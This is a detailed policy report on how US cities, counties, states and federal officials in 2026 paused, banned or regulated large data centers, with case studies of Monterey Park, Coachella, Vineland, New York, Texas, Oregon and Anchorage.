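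Public ownership of the utility helps explain why Seattle's response included electricity prices. Oklahoma City and Tulsa adopted pauses without owning an electric utility, so public ownership doesn't explain the pause itself. It may have intensified the dispute, because residents had a specific figure to oppose, 369 MW, and the officials they wrote to had authority over the utility.

The email campaign probably sped up Seattle's decision. Wilson raised the idea of a pause within days of the campaign's start, and Ben Jones of 350 Seattle said council members had repeatedly told the group that the volume of messages was motivating them. Jones has an interest in crediting the campaign, but the timing supports his account. Oklahoma City's council acted on a request from its own staff, without a mass campaign.

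Oklahoma City's size limit is nearly four times Seattle's, though both cities wanted to keep smaller data centers. Possible reasons are Seattle City Light's tight power supply and the industry's presence at Oklahoma City's May meeting, but neither city has cited either one.

Atlanta's 2024 restrictions may have made a pause seem unnecessary, though this is also a guess. Atlanta already had rules to build on, while Oklahoma City had no zoning category for data centers and needed time to write one. But Tulsa had rules too, and its council decided to pause while it rewrote them.

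## Where did residents seek a permanent ban or fight a project already under way?

In early 2026, Monterey Park, California, went from a 45-day pause on data centers to a permanent ban in three months. Its voters then approved a ban that the city council can't repeal. Coachella, California, banned data centers in August, six months after its council signed a contract that depended on a data center. In Vineland, New Jersey, where a large data center was already running, three homeowners sued over the noise in December.

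### The Monterey Park proposal

Monterey Park has about 60,000 residents and lies eight miles east of downtown Los Angeles. HMC StratCap, a developer with an Australian parent company, wanted to turn an obsolete office property there into a 49.5 MW data center, according to CoStar News' *US data center backlash takes shape in Los Angeles* (2026). The site, at 1977 Saturn Street, is in a business park. The plans included 247,000 square feet of space, a new substation and 24 diesel backup generators, according to Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026). The developer said the project would generate more than $5 million a year and promised a public park and "no pass-through costs" for residents.

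The city had already planned for data centers. In 2023 it adopted a plan for another district that listed them as a main use, and in 2024 it wrote rules for them in the Saturn Street business park. Those rules required a data center to have a development agreement, a contract that the council must approve by ordinance. The city's community development director described this history in April, in Monterey Park City Council's *MPK City Council Meeting* (2026). As late as November 2025, city staff found that the project would have no significant environmental effects.

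The Monterey Park proposal spent two years in the planning department before it appeared on council agendas, according to LAist's *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*. Steven Kung, who lived about 1,300 feet from the site, learned of it from a social media post his husband showed him. He joined No Data Center Monterey Park, a group that held teach-ins, knocked on doors and handed out yard signs. Hundreds of people came to council meetings over several months. In December the developer agreed to prepare a full environmental impact report, but opponents of the project kept campaigning.

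### From a pause to a vote

Monterey Park's council adopted a moratorium on data centers in January (City of Monterey Park, *City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium*, 2026) and voted to call a special election for June 2 (City of Monterey Park, *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026*, 2026). It banned data centers in April, according to a staff report for Coachella's council (Bogard and Guiboa, *Urgency Ordinance Establishing a Temporary (45-Day) Moratorium on Data Center Development*, 2026). *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* (Betz, 2026) reported the June count before officials certified the result.

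| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | 45-day pause | Unanimous |
| March 4 | Extension of the pause to January 21, 2027 | Unanimous |
| March 4 | Placement of a ban, Measure NDC, on the June ballot | 5–0 |
| April 20 | Ordinances banning data centers and declaring them a public nuisance | Passed |
| June 2 | Measure NDC | 10,321 to 1,362, or 88 percent in favor |

Monterey Park's April ordinances already banned data centers, but a later council could have repealed them. Measure NDC put the ban into the land-use part of the city's general plan, which only voters can amend, according to the city's *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition* (2026). *Governing* called Monterey Park the first US city to ban data centers by a public vote.

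That protection also makes drafting mistakes harder to fix. The measure's definition of a data center includes "dedicated space within a building" that houses a large group of networked computers for "off-site and on-site users". Read literally, it could cover a hospital's server room that also serves the hospital's clinics elsewhere. The council's ordinances allow server rooms that support only another use on the same site, but the measure has no such exception. A court would probably not apply the measure to a hospital, but if one did, the city would need another election to change the wording.

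### How the developer responded

HMC StratCap's lawyer, James Pugh, wrote to the council on the afternoon of February 4, the day it was due to discuss a ban. He argued that the supposedly general ban was aimed at his client alone, because it had the only proposed data center in the city. He threatened claims for an unconstitutional taking and for violations of due process and equal protection.

In *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026), Monterey Park's city attorney, Karl Berger, replied that the project needed a development agreement and a zone change. Both are legislative decisions, which judges seldom interfere with. In March he told the council that the developer didn't appear to have a legally vested project, LAist reported.

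Berger had the stronger position. California generally protects a developer only after it has a building permit and has spent substantial money relying on it, and HMC StratCap had no approval. Pugh's complaint about targeting had some factual basis, since the council acted only after residents objected to this project, but no judge considered the complaint. By early April the company had withdrawn its application and said it would not contest Measure NDC.

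The company also seems to have limited its losses. Its parent, DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, had bought two neighboring properties for $39 million and $33.5 million. It agreed to sell both for roughly what it had paid, according to Real Estate Source's *DigiCo sells LA data centre sites*, and avoided a further $10 million payment that depended on development approval. DigiCo expected to complete the sale by the end of 2026. A taking claim would have been difficult to win after a sale at that price. A photograph published with Golden State's *Regulate data centers?* (2026) shows an unoccupied office building still on the site in September.

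### Coachella's contract and its reversal

Coachella had gone further than Monterey Park toward accepting a data center. In February 2026 its council signed an agreement with Stronghold Power Systems to build and run equipment for a city-owned electric utility. Bogard and Guiboa explain that Stronghold's data center campus would be the utility's first customer.

The first phase would have put six buildings totaling about 3 million square feet on 240 acres at the city's eastern edge. It would have drawn 270 to 300 MW, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella Residents Pack Town Hall Over Proposed AI Data Center* (2026). A possible second phase would have added 210 acres and 300 MW, The Riverside Record reported.

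In April, Coachella officials said that they hadn't approved the data center campus and that it would need an environmental impact report. Residents were already asking for a pause. Resident Stephanie Ambriz told the council, "You can build a utility without data centers," according to KVCR News' *Coachella residents call for data center moratorium as debate expands* (2026). Viva La Causa, a local activist group, spent months going door to door. At a council meeting on May 27, the developer was the only person who spoke in favor of the project during more than five hours of public comment, PS Tribune (2026) reported.

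On June 4 the Coachella City Council adopted a 45-day pause and voted to end the utility agreement. In July it extended the pause to give staff time to finish drafting a ban (Bluto, 2026). The council unanimously gave the ban initial approval on August 12, and it gave final approval on August 26. *Coachella City Council passes permanent ban on data centers* (Reyes, 2026) reported that the ordinance was due to take effect 30 days later.

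Coachella's ordinance covers any structure or site that houses computers for storing, processing or transmitting data, but exempts server rooms that support another business, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella City Council Expected to Permanently Ban Data Centers Citywide* (2026). KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers as opposition swells* (2026) describes the ban more narrowly, as covering "large-scale" data centers.

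### Water, heat and jobs in the desert

Coachella residents were already worried about their drinking water when the data center was proposed. Stronghold's chief executive, Scott Bailey, replied that the project would use non-potable canal water. That would have spared the drinking supply, but the Coachella Canal carries Colorado River water, which local farms also need.

The heat also makes cooling harder. Dry cooling needs more electricity when the outside air is hot, and evaporative cooling works less well during humid spells in late summer. A resident of nearby Palm Springs made a similar point at a council meeting there. Nobody could say how serious the problem would be at Stronghold's site because the company hadn't submitted any environmental studies.

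Coachella's need for revenue was the developer's best argument. In May, Stronghold promised $21 million a year and hundreds of jobs. By August, Bailey was estimating $54 million a year in public revenue from the first phase alone. The later estimate covered more recipients, including schools and the local water district, which may explain part of the increase. Even the lower figure would come to about $500 a year for each of the city's roughly 42,000 residents, compared with about $83 per resident from the $5 million promised in Monterey Park.

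Kendra Reif, the city's community development director, said data centers create relatively few permanent jobs for the land and infrastructure they use, The Riverside Record reported. She wanted to keep industrial land for employers that would hire more people. That reasoning is sound if such employers want the land, but otherwise the city gives up revenue from data centers without gaining jobs.

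Some residents objected to the suggestion that a poorer city should welcome the project. The mayor of Indian Wells, a wealthy city nearby, supported the project in a newspaper column, and Coachella's mayor, Frank Figueroa, told him to stay out of it. Juan De Lara, a professor whose family lives in Coachella, said some people saw the eastern valley as a "dumping ground" for things the western side didn't want.

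Coachella took a larger legal risk than Monterey Park because it ended a signed contract, and a developer can sue for breach even if the zoning ban is valid. City officials warned that litigation was highly likely, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella City Council Halts Data Center Project, Cuts Ties with Stronghold Power* (2026). No lawsuit by Stronghold is on record. Figueroa has asked staff to study a ballot measure that would protect the ban from future councils, but no vote date is on record.

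### Vineland's data center and the Microsoft contract

Vineland is a residential and farming community about 40 miles south of Philadelphia. DataOne owns the data center campus there, and Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out computing power for AI, uses it to serve Microsoft. One Chinese news brief puts the campus's capacity at 300 MW.

In September 2025, Nebius announced its contract with Microsoft, worth about $17.4 billion through 2031, or about $19.4 billion if Microsoft buys extra capacity. Microsoft would pay this for computing over several years, so it has to cover chips, electricity, staff and profit as well as buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed AI data center faces backlash over 62 unpermitted gas turbines* calls the site a "$19.4B facility", which matches the contract's upper value. No construction cost for the campus is on record.

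The dispute over approvals centers on the power supply. In August, Simon (2026) reported in *New Jersey's largest data center accused of ‘violating federal law’* that thermal drone footage showed the site running on dozens of generators without permits. Tom's Hardware put the number at 62 and reported complaints about illegal construction and a 1.5-million-gallon tank of liquefied natural gas.

Generating power on site reduces demand on the regional grid but moves the machinery closer to homes. Residents describe whining, rumbling and vibration, and some compare the sound to a jet engine, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms representing them. Their description is plausible because 62 identical machines running together are about 18 decibels louder than one, which makes them about as loud as a single machine heard from one-eighth the distance.

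Three homeowners filed a proposed class action against Microsoft, Nebius and DataOne in federal court on December 2 over alleged noise from a New Jersey data center campus. Two earlier noise suits named only the campus's owner, according to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026). EconoTimes' *Families Sue Microsoft Over Alleged Noise at New Jersey Data Center* (2026) reported that the new complaint also claims the noise has lowered property values. A judge must still decide whether the three can represent their neighbors, and no court has ruled on their claims.

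### What a town can do once building has begun

Once a project is under way, a town's strongest tool is usually a permit the project still needs. In September, regulators fined DataOne more than $1 million for running generators without permits, according to DoNews' *美新泽西居民起诉微软等公司因AI数据中心噪音扰民* (2026), an AI-generated news brief that should be read with some caution. If Microsoft paid its $17.4 billion evenly over five years, $1 million would equal less than three hours of payments. A fine that small is unlikely to change how the site operates. An order to switch off the generators would matter much more, but that decision may belong to state regulators rather than the town.

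A town can also enforce conditions on a project, such as noise limits, generator testing hours or a required sound wall, but only if it wrote them into the approval. For a by-right project, it may have only its general noise ordinance, and a low hum can disturb people without exceeding the decibel limit.

Residents can sue for nuisance even if the operator obeys the local ordinance, because a court can still find that the noise unreasonably interferes with their homes. Residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, are suing Microsoft for nuisance over a low hum that is hard to measure (Freedman, 2026, *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*). A nuisance suit can lead to damages or quieter equipment, but it is slow, and the neighbors have to live with the noise in the meantime.

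Opponents have a better chance if they challenge the approval before construction gets far. In Imperial County, California, the city of Imperial and the Sierra Club sued over the 330 MW project whose developer was also fighting the county's pause. On September 9, Judge Brooks Anderholt halted the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). He found that the county had wrongly approved a merger of land parcels before completing an environmental review of the whole project. The county could still approve the data center after a proper review.

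Tax agreements also give towns leverage over developers. Some Texas cities and counties now put restrictions on data centers into the incentive deals they sign, according to The Texas Tribune. A town could make a tax break depend on noise limits or a minimum number of permanent jobs, and end it if the company doesn't meet those terms. A town that has already granted an unconditional tax break can't easily add them later.

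### Why New Jersey towns turn to bans

New Jersey prohibits most development pauses, so a town that wants to stop data centers has to change its zoning permanently or negotiate over each project. That is a harder choice than towns in Ohio or North Carolina face. GatherGov counted 33 New Jersey jurisdictions in a formal process by September, but some of these processes were only studies or proposals, not bans. The count also doesn't show whether events in Vineland prompted any of them.

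Unlike a temporary pause, a permanent ban legally requires the council to show that excluding data centers is itself a reasonable land-use decision. The council usually has to go through the full zoning amendment process, and the ban should fit the town's long-term plan.

A Michigan township that bans data centers risks breaking the state's rule against excluding a land use entirely, though a short pause may avoid that problem. In New Jersey, a town generally reviews an application under the rules in force when the developer submitted it, so a new ban may not apply to the project that prompted it.

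### Testing the case for a ban

Supporters want certainty that a ban will last. Residents in Monterey Park had attended meetings for months, and at the April hearing one of them, Dave Jones, pointed out that the council had voted for data centers before voting against them. He said it could change its mind again and urged people to approve Measure NDC as well. His argument applies to any ban that a council adopts alone. Marshall County's commissioners in Indiana counted the ease of lifting their ban as an advantage. A ban approved by voters protects residents much better from having to fight again, though a state legislature could still override it.

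Construction unions argued at the same hearing that Monterey Park should judge each project separately. A speaker for a regional laborers' council told city council members, "You can kill a project at any moment." That was true of HMC StratCap's proposal, since the city council could have refused the development agreement. But city staff could have approved a project classed as a "data processing facility" without a council vote if it met fixed standards. The ban prevented that, although the city council could also have done so by requiring its own approval for both uses.

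The cities do lose revenue, but less than the developers estimate, because the developers compare a data center with an empty site. Another business might eventually pay taxes and employ people there. Monterey Park can absorb the loss more easily than Coachella, where the promised revenue per resident was several times larger.

The legal risk depends heavily on timing and on how a city adopts its ban. Monterey Park acted before its developer had any approval, and no suit followed. In Emporia, Kansas, a county court ordered a vote on a proposed ban but suspended the ordinance's legal effect, so the ban might not stop a data center even if voters approve it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026).

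A ban may also send a project to another town. Vernon, another Los Angeles suburb, was already attracting data centers with cheaper electricity. In November 2025 Digital Realty bought a 5.4-acre site there for $48.8 million, across the street from a data center under construction, according to The Real Deal's *Digital Realty buys site for data center in LA suburb Vernon* (2025). The purchase came before Monterey Park's ban, but it shows that developers had an alternative nearby.

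Moving a data center to Vernon would spare Monterey Park the generators and noise but do little for residents worried about regional air quality or the power supply. Neighboring cities can respond with their own bans, as Alhambra's council did before asking voters to confirm the decision in November. Such bans push developers farther away, possibly toward places like Adelanto, in the Mojave Desert. Adelanto's planning commission rejected zoning changes in August that might have allowed data centers, but the city council has the final say.

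## Did the states back, forbid or replace local pauses?

Pennsylvania's towns, like New Jersey's, can't adopt an ordinary pause unless the legislature gives them the power or the state's Supreme Court reverses its 2001 ruling. New York, Texas and Oregon imposed their own freezes in 2026. West Virginia had already overridden local rules for some data centers.

### Pennsylvania's three-year bill

House Bill 2533 would stop new "high impact" data centers of 25 MW or more for three years, the length activists in Pennsylvania had demanded. It would also order new studies and let municipalities prohibit data centers, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). Legislators had introduced the bill by June 8, but there is no record of a vote.

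The power to ban data centers could matter more than the pause. Pennsylvania courts generally expect each municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere within its borders, so a township that bans data centers today risks a lawsuit. A state law permitting such bans would give the township a much better defense.

The three-year pause carries some legal risk because the US Supreme Court has suggested that pauses longer than one year deserve more skepticism. New York's legislators also started with three years, then cut their pause to one.

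House Bill 1834 would instead address electricity costs by having Pennsylvania's utility commission set terms for large data centers, much like a large-load tariff. That could protect ratepayers, but it wouldn't give a township time to write zoning rules. For now, a Pennsylvania township has to get its rules ready before a developer applies.

### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide pause. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped data centers above 20 MW until November 2027 while a new council studied their effects on the grid and ratepayers. It passed on April 14, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24.

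Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a project in Jay. A developer was already working there on the site of the Androscoggin Mill, which closed in 2023, and supporters expected the data center to significantly boost the region's economy. According to Stateside, Mills planned to set up a similar council anyway.

She objected to one missing exemption, which the legislature could have added. Many local pauses have one, including Tulsa's and Rowan County's. An exemption that names a single project can look like favoritism, as it did in Oklahoma City, but the bill could have exempted every project already under way.

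The veto didn't affect local powers, and Bangor adopted its own pause the same month.

By June, legislators in 13 other states had considered statewide pauses, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government. Virginia's bill applied to data centers as small as 1 MW, while those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW. New Hampshire's pause would have lasted one year, and Vermont's would have run until 2030. A Kansas bill applied only to counties short of water.

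Bills in Virginia, Georgia, South Dakota and Wisconsin failed to advance. In Michigan, where a bill would have stopped local approvals until April 2027, Governor Gretchen Whitmer said she opposed any effort to block data centers, States Newsroom reported. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to adopt a pause, while governors and legislators hesitated to follow New York.

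### New York's freeze on environmental permits

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4. Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it, but on July 14 she issued a narrower measure, Executive Order No. 62, which created the country's first statewide data center pause.

The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. A permit is discretionary if officials can decide whether to grant it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) lists air, water, wetland and stormwater permits among those the freeze may cover. The freeze applies to expansions as well as new sites.

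The order makes three kinds of exception:

- applications that the department had accepted as complete by July 14;
- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care;
- permits that a project needs from local governments.

Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) describes these exceptions. The law firm also reads the order as temporarily barring state environmental reviews of individual projects. That could also delay local decisions that depend on such a review.

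The freeze lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a general study of data centers' environmental effects. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no fixed end date.

| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A statute | An executive order, which a governor can withdraw |
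| Size | Above 20 MW | 50 MW or more |
| What it stops | New data center permits | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| Length | One year | Until the study is finished |
| Other terms | Separate utility rates, energy efficiency goals, labor protections and benefits for host communities | A framework to guide local negotiations over jobs, wages and community investment |
| Status in early December 2026 | Passed, but not yet signed | In force |

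A 49.5 MW data center, the size of the one proposed in Monterey Park, would fall just below the order's threshold but well above the bill's. Most of the disputed projects in New York are far larger, including a 635 MW proposal with 316 diesel generators near Massena and a 300 MW one in Lysander, near Syracuse. When Hochul signed the order, four hyperscale data centers were operating in the state and 39 more had applications pending, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

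The bill requires a report from the Department of Environmental Conservation, but the report isn't due until at least 18 months after the bill becomes law. By then, the pause would have been over for six months unless the legislature extended it.

Hochul may still have to decide on the bill. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was on its way to her desk in early December and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

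New York's order supports local pauses more than it replaces them. Lysander's town board adopted a six-month pause on May 7, with more than 350 residents at the meeting. That pause was due to end in early November, but the state freeze can still hold up the project there if it needs environmental permits. St. Lawrence County, which includes Massena, decided against a pause of its own and urged its municipalities to consider theirs.

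### Texas: a grid audit and an eight-week permit freeze

After legal pressure defeated local pauses in Hood and Hill counties, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, used state agencies to delay data centers throughout Texas.

On August 3 Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand it had ever served. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the new requests.

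Each developer had to disclose:

- its tax breaks and other public aid;
- its expected use of power and water, and its cooling technology;
- any power plants of its own;
- its plans to limit noise, light and traffic;
- who owns and controls the project.

The audit could help separate real projects from speculative ones, as AEP Ohio's large-load tariff appears to have done.

A developer with its own gas plant could get around a hold on grid connections. On September 21 Abbott made that harder by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality not to issue permits for data center projects until ERCOT and the state's water agency had finished their reviews. The commission handles air permits for power plants and stormwater permits for construction sites.

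Enforcement was patchy at first. In October two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that an automated filing system was still approving some construction permits. The commission suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and required paper applications.

Abbott lost reelection on November 3. Ten days later his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the commission was issuing permits again, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. The permit freeze had lasted about eight weeks. One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant of about 750 MW that would serve a SpaceX data center.

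When Abbott let permits resume, ERCOT had collected audit answers for 433 of the 465 projects it asked about but had not published any findings. Its report is due on December 10, and state utility regulators plan to discuss it on December 17. The August hold on grid connections came from a separate order, and there is no record that he has lifted it.

The governor-elect, Democrat Gina Hinojosa, had predicted that Abbott would end the freeze right after the election. She has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. The legislature convenes on January 12, and she takes office a week later.

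As governor, she can replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the two state commissions. But laws passed in the spring generally wouldn't take effect until September 1, 2027, so her moratorium could last more than seven months if she waited for them.

### Oregon: from state land to pollution permits

On September 8, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek told every state agency to stop work on unapproved requests to buy, lease or cross state property for a data center. She had already canceled the sale of about 32 acres of state land in Salem. Her office acknowledged in *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land* that the state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium".

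That order applied to few projects because most developers build on private land. Officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has more than a dozen hyperscale data centers, didn't expect it to slow construction much, according to OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026).

A month later Kotek went much further, directing the state's environmental regulator in a letter dated October 9 to pause air and water pollution permits for new and expanding data centers. She also told it to stop processing requests from cities and counties to change their wastewater permits for data centers. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reported that most hyperscale projects can't be built without these permits, even on private land. The order comes close to the statewide moratorium that her office had said it couldn't impose, and a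 developer challenging the order could quote that admission in court.

Kotek said she wanted time to consider recommendations from her data center advisory committee, due by the end of the year, and to let the legislature act on them in 2027. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president, complained that the governor had acted "abruptly" and without consulting the workers, businesses and municipalities affected. The point about municipalities is fair, despite Amazon's obvious interest, because the letter also stops cities from changing their own permits.

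Both Oregon orders run until July 1, 2027, and neither appears to have changed since October. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action, a group that campaigns on the issue in eastern Oregon, welcomed the permit pause but said the state still needed new laws.

### West Virginia overrides local rules

West Virginia, by contrast, forbids local pauses on certain data centers. House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025, bars counties and cities from using local ordinances to limit qualifying "high impact" data centers. It gives the same protection to microgrid districts, areas where private power plants can supply data centers directly. County commissions also can't use their zoning powers to bargain over these projects' noise or distance from homes.

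The law also affects the revenue that usually makes a data center attractive to local officials. The host county receives 30 percent of the property tax from one of these projects, and half goes toward reducing the state's income tax.

Preemption gives developers certainty because they deal with one set of rules instead of lobbying hundreds of local governments, each of which may change its code after a crowded meeting. But if the state removes local rules on noise, water and farmland without writing its own, residents have little protection beyond state pollution permits and nuisance suits.

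### Congress and the White House

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. Neither bill has become law.

The proposed federal moratorium would stop construction of new data centers nationwide until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale. Unlike a town's pause, it would depend on a separate law about AI, which Congress would have no deadline to pass, so it could last for years.

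In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 MW and to make federal land available for them. The order doesn't override county zoning. In December 2025, he asked his advisers to draft a law preempting many state AI regulations, but he told them it shouldn't preempt state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

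Trump has also called the opposition a "China PR thing". Experts told PolitiFact that the claim was exaggerated, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Foreign propaganda may repeat residents' complaints, but it is a poor explanation for why hundreds of people came to meetings in places like Lysander about projects near their homes.

### Would a state rule stop projects from moving next door?

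Supporters of state action argue that a local pause only pushes a project into the next county. Some local officials worry about this. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause in August after developers approached neighboring communities, although it had received no proposal. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown.

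These cases show that officials expect projects to spread, but they don't show that any pause made a developer move. Harpersville and Superior were reacting to developers' interest in nearby places, and nothing suggests that a pause elsewhere had caused that interest. A pause could still plausibly push a developer into the next county, because land on both sides of a county line may be close to the same transmission line.

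A statewide freeze would stop developers from avoiding a local pause by moving elsewhere in the state, but they could still move to another state. A Wisconsin moratorium wouldn't have applied to Google's project in Hermantown, Minnesota.

Electricity bills are harder to protect, because grids often cover several states. Suppose Pennsylvania passed its three-year pause and a developer moved a 300 MW project to Ohio. Pennsylvania's residents would avoid its noise and water use. But both states belong to the PJM grid, so the project could still raise capacity prices for Pennsylvania's ratepayers.

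The case for acting at the state level is stronger in Texas and New York than in Pennsylvania, at least on electricity costs. ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas, and New York's grid operator serves only New York, so a state rule in either place applies to nearly all the new data centers that compete for the same power supply.

### Whose decision is it?

Statewide freezes and preemption both take decisions away from local governments, because towns can't approve data centers during a freeze or refuse them under preemption.

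| State | Can a locality block a large data center for now? | Can a large data center go ahead if the locality wants it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Not with a pause, only through its zoning rules | Yes, but not for three years if H.B. 2533 passes |
| Maine | Yes, with renewable 180-day moratoriums | Yes |
| New York | Yes | Not if it can use 50 MW and still needs a discretionary state permit |
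| Texas | Doubtful for counties, which generally lack zoning power | Environmental permits are available again, but the grid audit isn't finished |
| Oregon | The governor's orders don't change local powers | Not if it needs a new air or water permit before July 2027 |
| West Virginia | No, if the project qualifies under the 2025 law | Yes |

Residents near a site have the strongest claim to decide about noise, farmland and traffic, because those effects fall mainly on them. Their claim is weaker on electricity prices, because a county that approves a data center collects property tax from it, while customers across the region share any price increase. People in other counties have no vote on the project, so the state has a good reason to step in on their behalf.

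By this standard, West Virginia's law is the hardest to defend because it removes local control over the effects that stay local. New York's order is easier to justify. Towns can still refuse a project, and they lose the power to approve one for only about a year.

That year can still hurt a town trying to replace a closed factory. In Ilion, New York, a developer wants to put a 200 MW data center on part of the former Remington Arms site and says the whole project would create more than 274 permanent jobs. Residents have raised concerns, so the town may not want it, but the order makes no exception for towns that do. A state could add one, perhaps for projects that local voters have approved, and require developers to cover any costs they create for customers elsewhere.

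## What rules can take the place of a pause?

A local government can replace a pause with zoning rules that define data centers, limit where they can go and list what a developer must prove. Anchorage, Alaska, adopted such rules in March 2026 without pausing. The city of Hood River, Oregon, paused first and had no draft of its data center rules on record by early December. Neither city had a data center application pending when it acted.

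### Anchorage's ordinance

Anchorage's closest zoning category to a data center was "data processing facility", an office where employees enter or analyze data. *AO 2026-27 Clarifying the Land Use Review Process for Data Centers* (Brawley and Volland, 2026) points out that the code allowed this use by right in some commercial and industrial districts. A developer could have claimed that a large server campus fit the category and needed only building permits.

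On February 17, Anchorage Assembly members Anna Brawley and Daniel Volland introduced an ordinance to close that gap. The draft, *AO No. 2026-27* (2026), defines a data center as a facility that houses servers and needs at least 20 MW at peak. Officials may count separate buildings with the same owner and purpose as one facility, so splitting a 60 MW campus into four 15 MW buildings wouldn't necessarily avoid the rules.

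However, a single 19 MW server hall would avoid them, and its developer could still try to use the old category. Must Read Alaska's *Anchorage Assembly Debates Regulations for Data Centers* (2026) reports suggestions at a February 27 work session to lower the threshold or add a server count. The threshold stayed at 20 MW.

The ordinance also relaxes some requirements for "small" data centers with fewer than 2,000 servers. A site with so few servers would reach 20 MW only if it used more than 10 kilowatts per server, including cooling. Some AI servers need that much, but ordinary ones use far less, so few sites are likely to count as small.

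Anchorage's draft ordinance made data centers a conditional use in industrial, port, airport and public-land districts, and kept them out of residential ones. It set no height limit specifically for data centers. The Assembly passed the ordinance 10–2 (Urbach, 2026, *Anchorage Blocks New Data Centers in ‘Residential Zones’*). A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Anchorage Adopts Framework for Data Centers and Energy-Intensive Uses* (2026), dates the adoption to March 27 and describes the permitted districts as commercial and industrial.

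That was 38 days after the ordinance was introduced. The Assembly saved months by skipping the usual review by the planning commission, which had a backlog. It also asked planning staff to study other places' rules afterward, so Anchorage adopted its standards before doing much of the research that a pause is meant to allow.

### Running a 60 MW project through the rules

Suppose a developer wants to build a 60 MW data center with several thousand servers on 80 acres of industrial land in Anchorage that borders homes on one side. The table follows the February draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the adopted version has the same main requirements.

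| Subject | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Noise | A study finding that the site will meet the city's existing noise limits at peak operation, both in its first phase and when fully built |
| Equipment | Cooling machinery and generators that are fully enclosed, or behind a wall if enclosing them isn't feasible |
| Distance | Buildings and equipment at least 200 feet from the homes, with dense landscaping on that side |
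| Electricity | A written statement from the utility that the grid can supply 60 MW at peak |
| Water | A written statement that the system can meet the site's daily demand at peak operation, if necessary after upgrades the developer pays for |
| Sewage | A similar statement from the wastewater utility |
| Fire and on-site power | Adequate fire suppression, and details of any power plant and its effects on neighbors |

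The setback would be easy to meet. If the site is square, each side is about 1,870 feet long, so a 200-foot strip beside the homes would take up at most 8.6 acres, or 11 percent of the land.

The electricity statement could be much harder to get. At full power all year, the data center would use as much electricity as about 51,000 average US homes. Anchorage has roughly 100,000 households, according to Must Read Alaska, and there are already concerns about energy shortages on its regional grid. The draft lets a developer solve a water or sewer shortage by paying for upgrades, but it has no similar provision for electricity.

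The developer could instead build a power plant on the site, because the draft requires the utility's statement only for power drawn from the grid. The plant would have to pass the noise study along with everything else.

The application could also fail because of wastewater. If the utility finds that the discharge would probably cause significant harm, the developer needs "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome that finding. Even with every document in order, the project would need a conditional use permit, which involves public notice and a discretionary review.

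The ordinance doesn't specify who pays for new power lines or plants. A state bill, SB 250, would have made data centers cover the utility costs they cause. It passed the Alaska Senate on May 16 but died in a House committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *After Local Zoning* (2026).

### Hood River's unfinished code

In April, the Hood River city council asked its staff to draft a pause, and on April 27 it unanimously adopted one lasting until December 31, Columbia Gorge News reported. No action by Hood River County is on record. The city's pause adds one to the 29 April adoptions in Bommarito's inventory. It also contradicts OPB's *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026), which said in July that no other Oregon city had enacted one.

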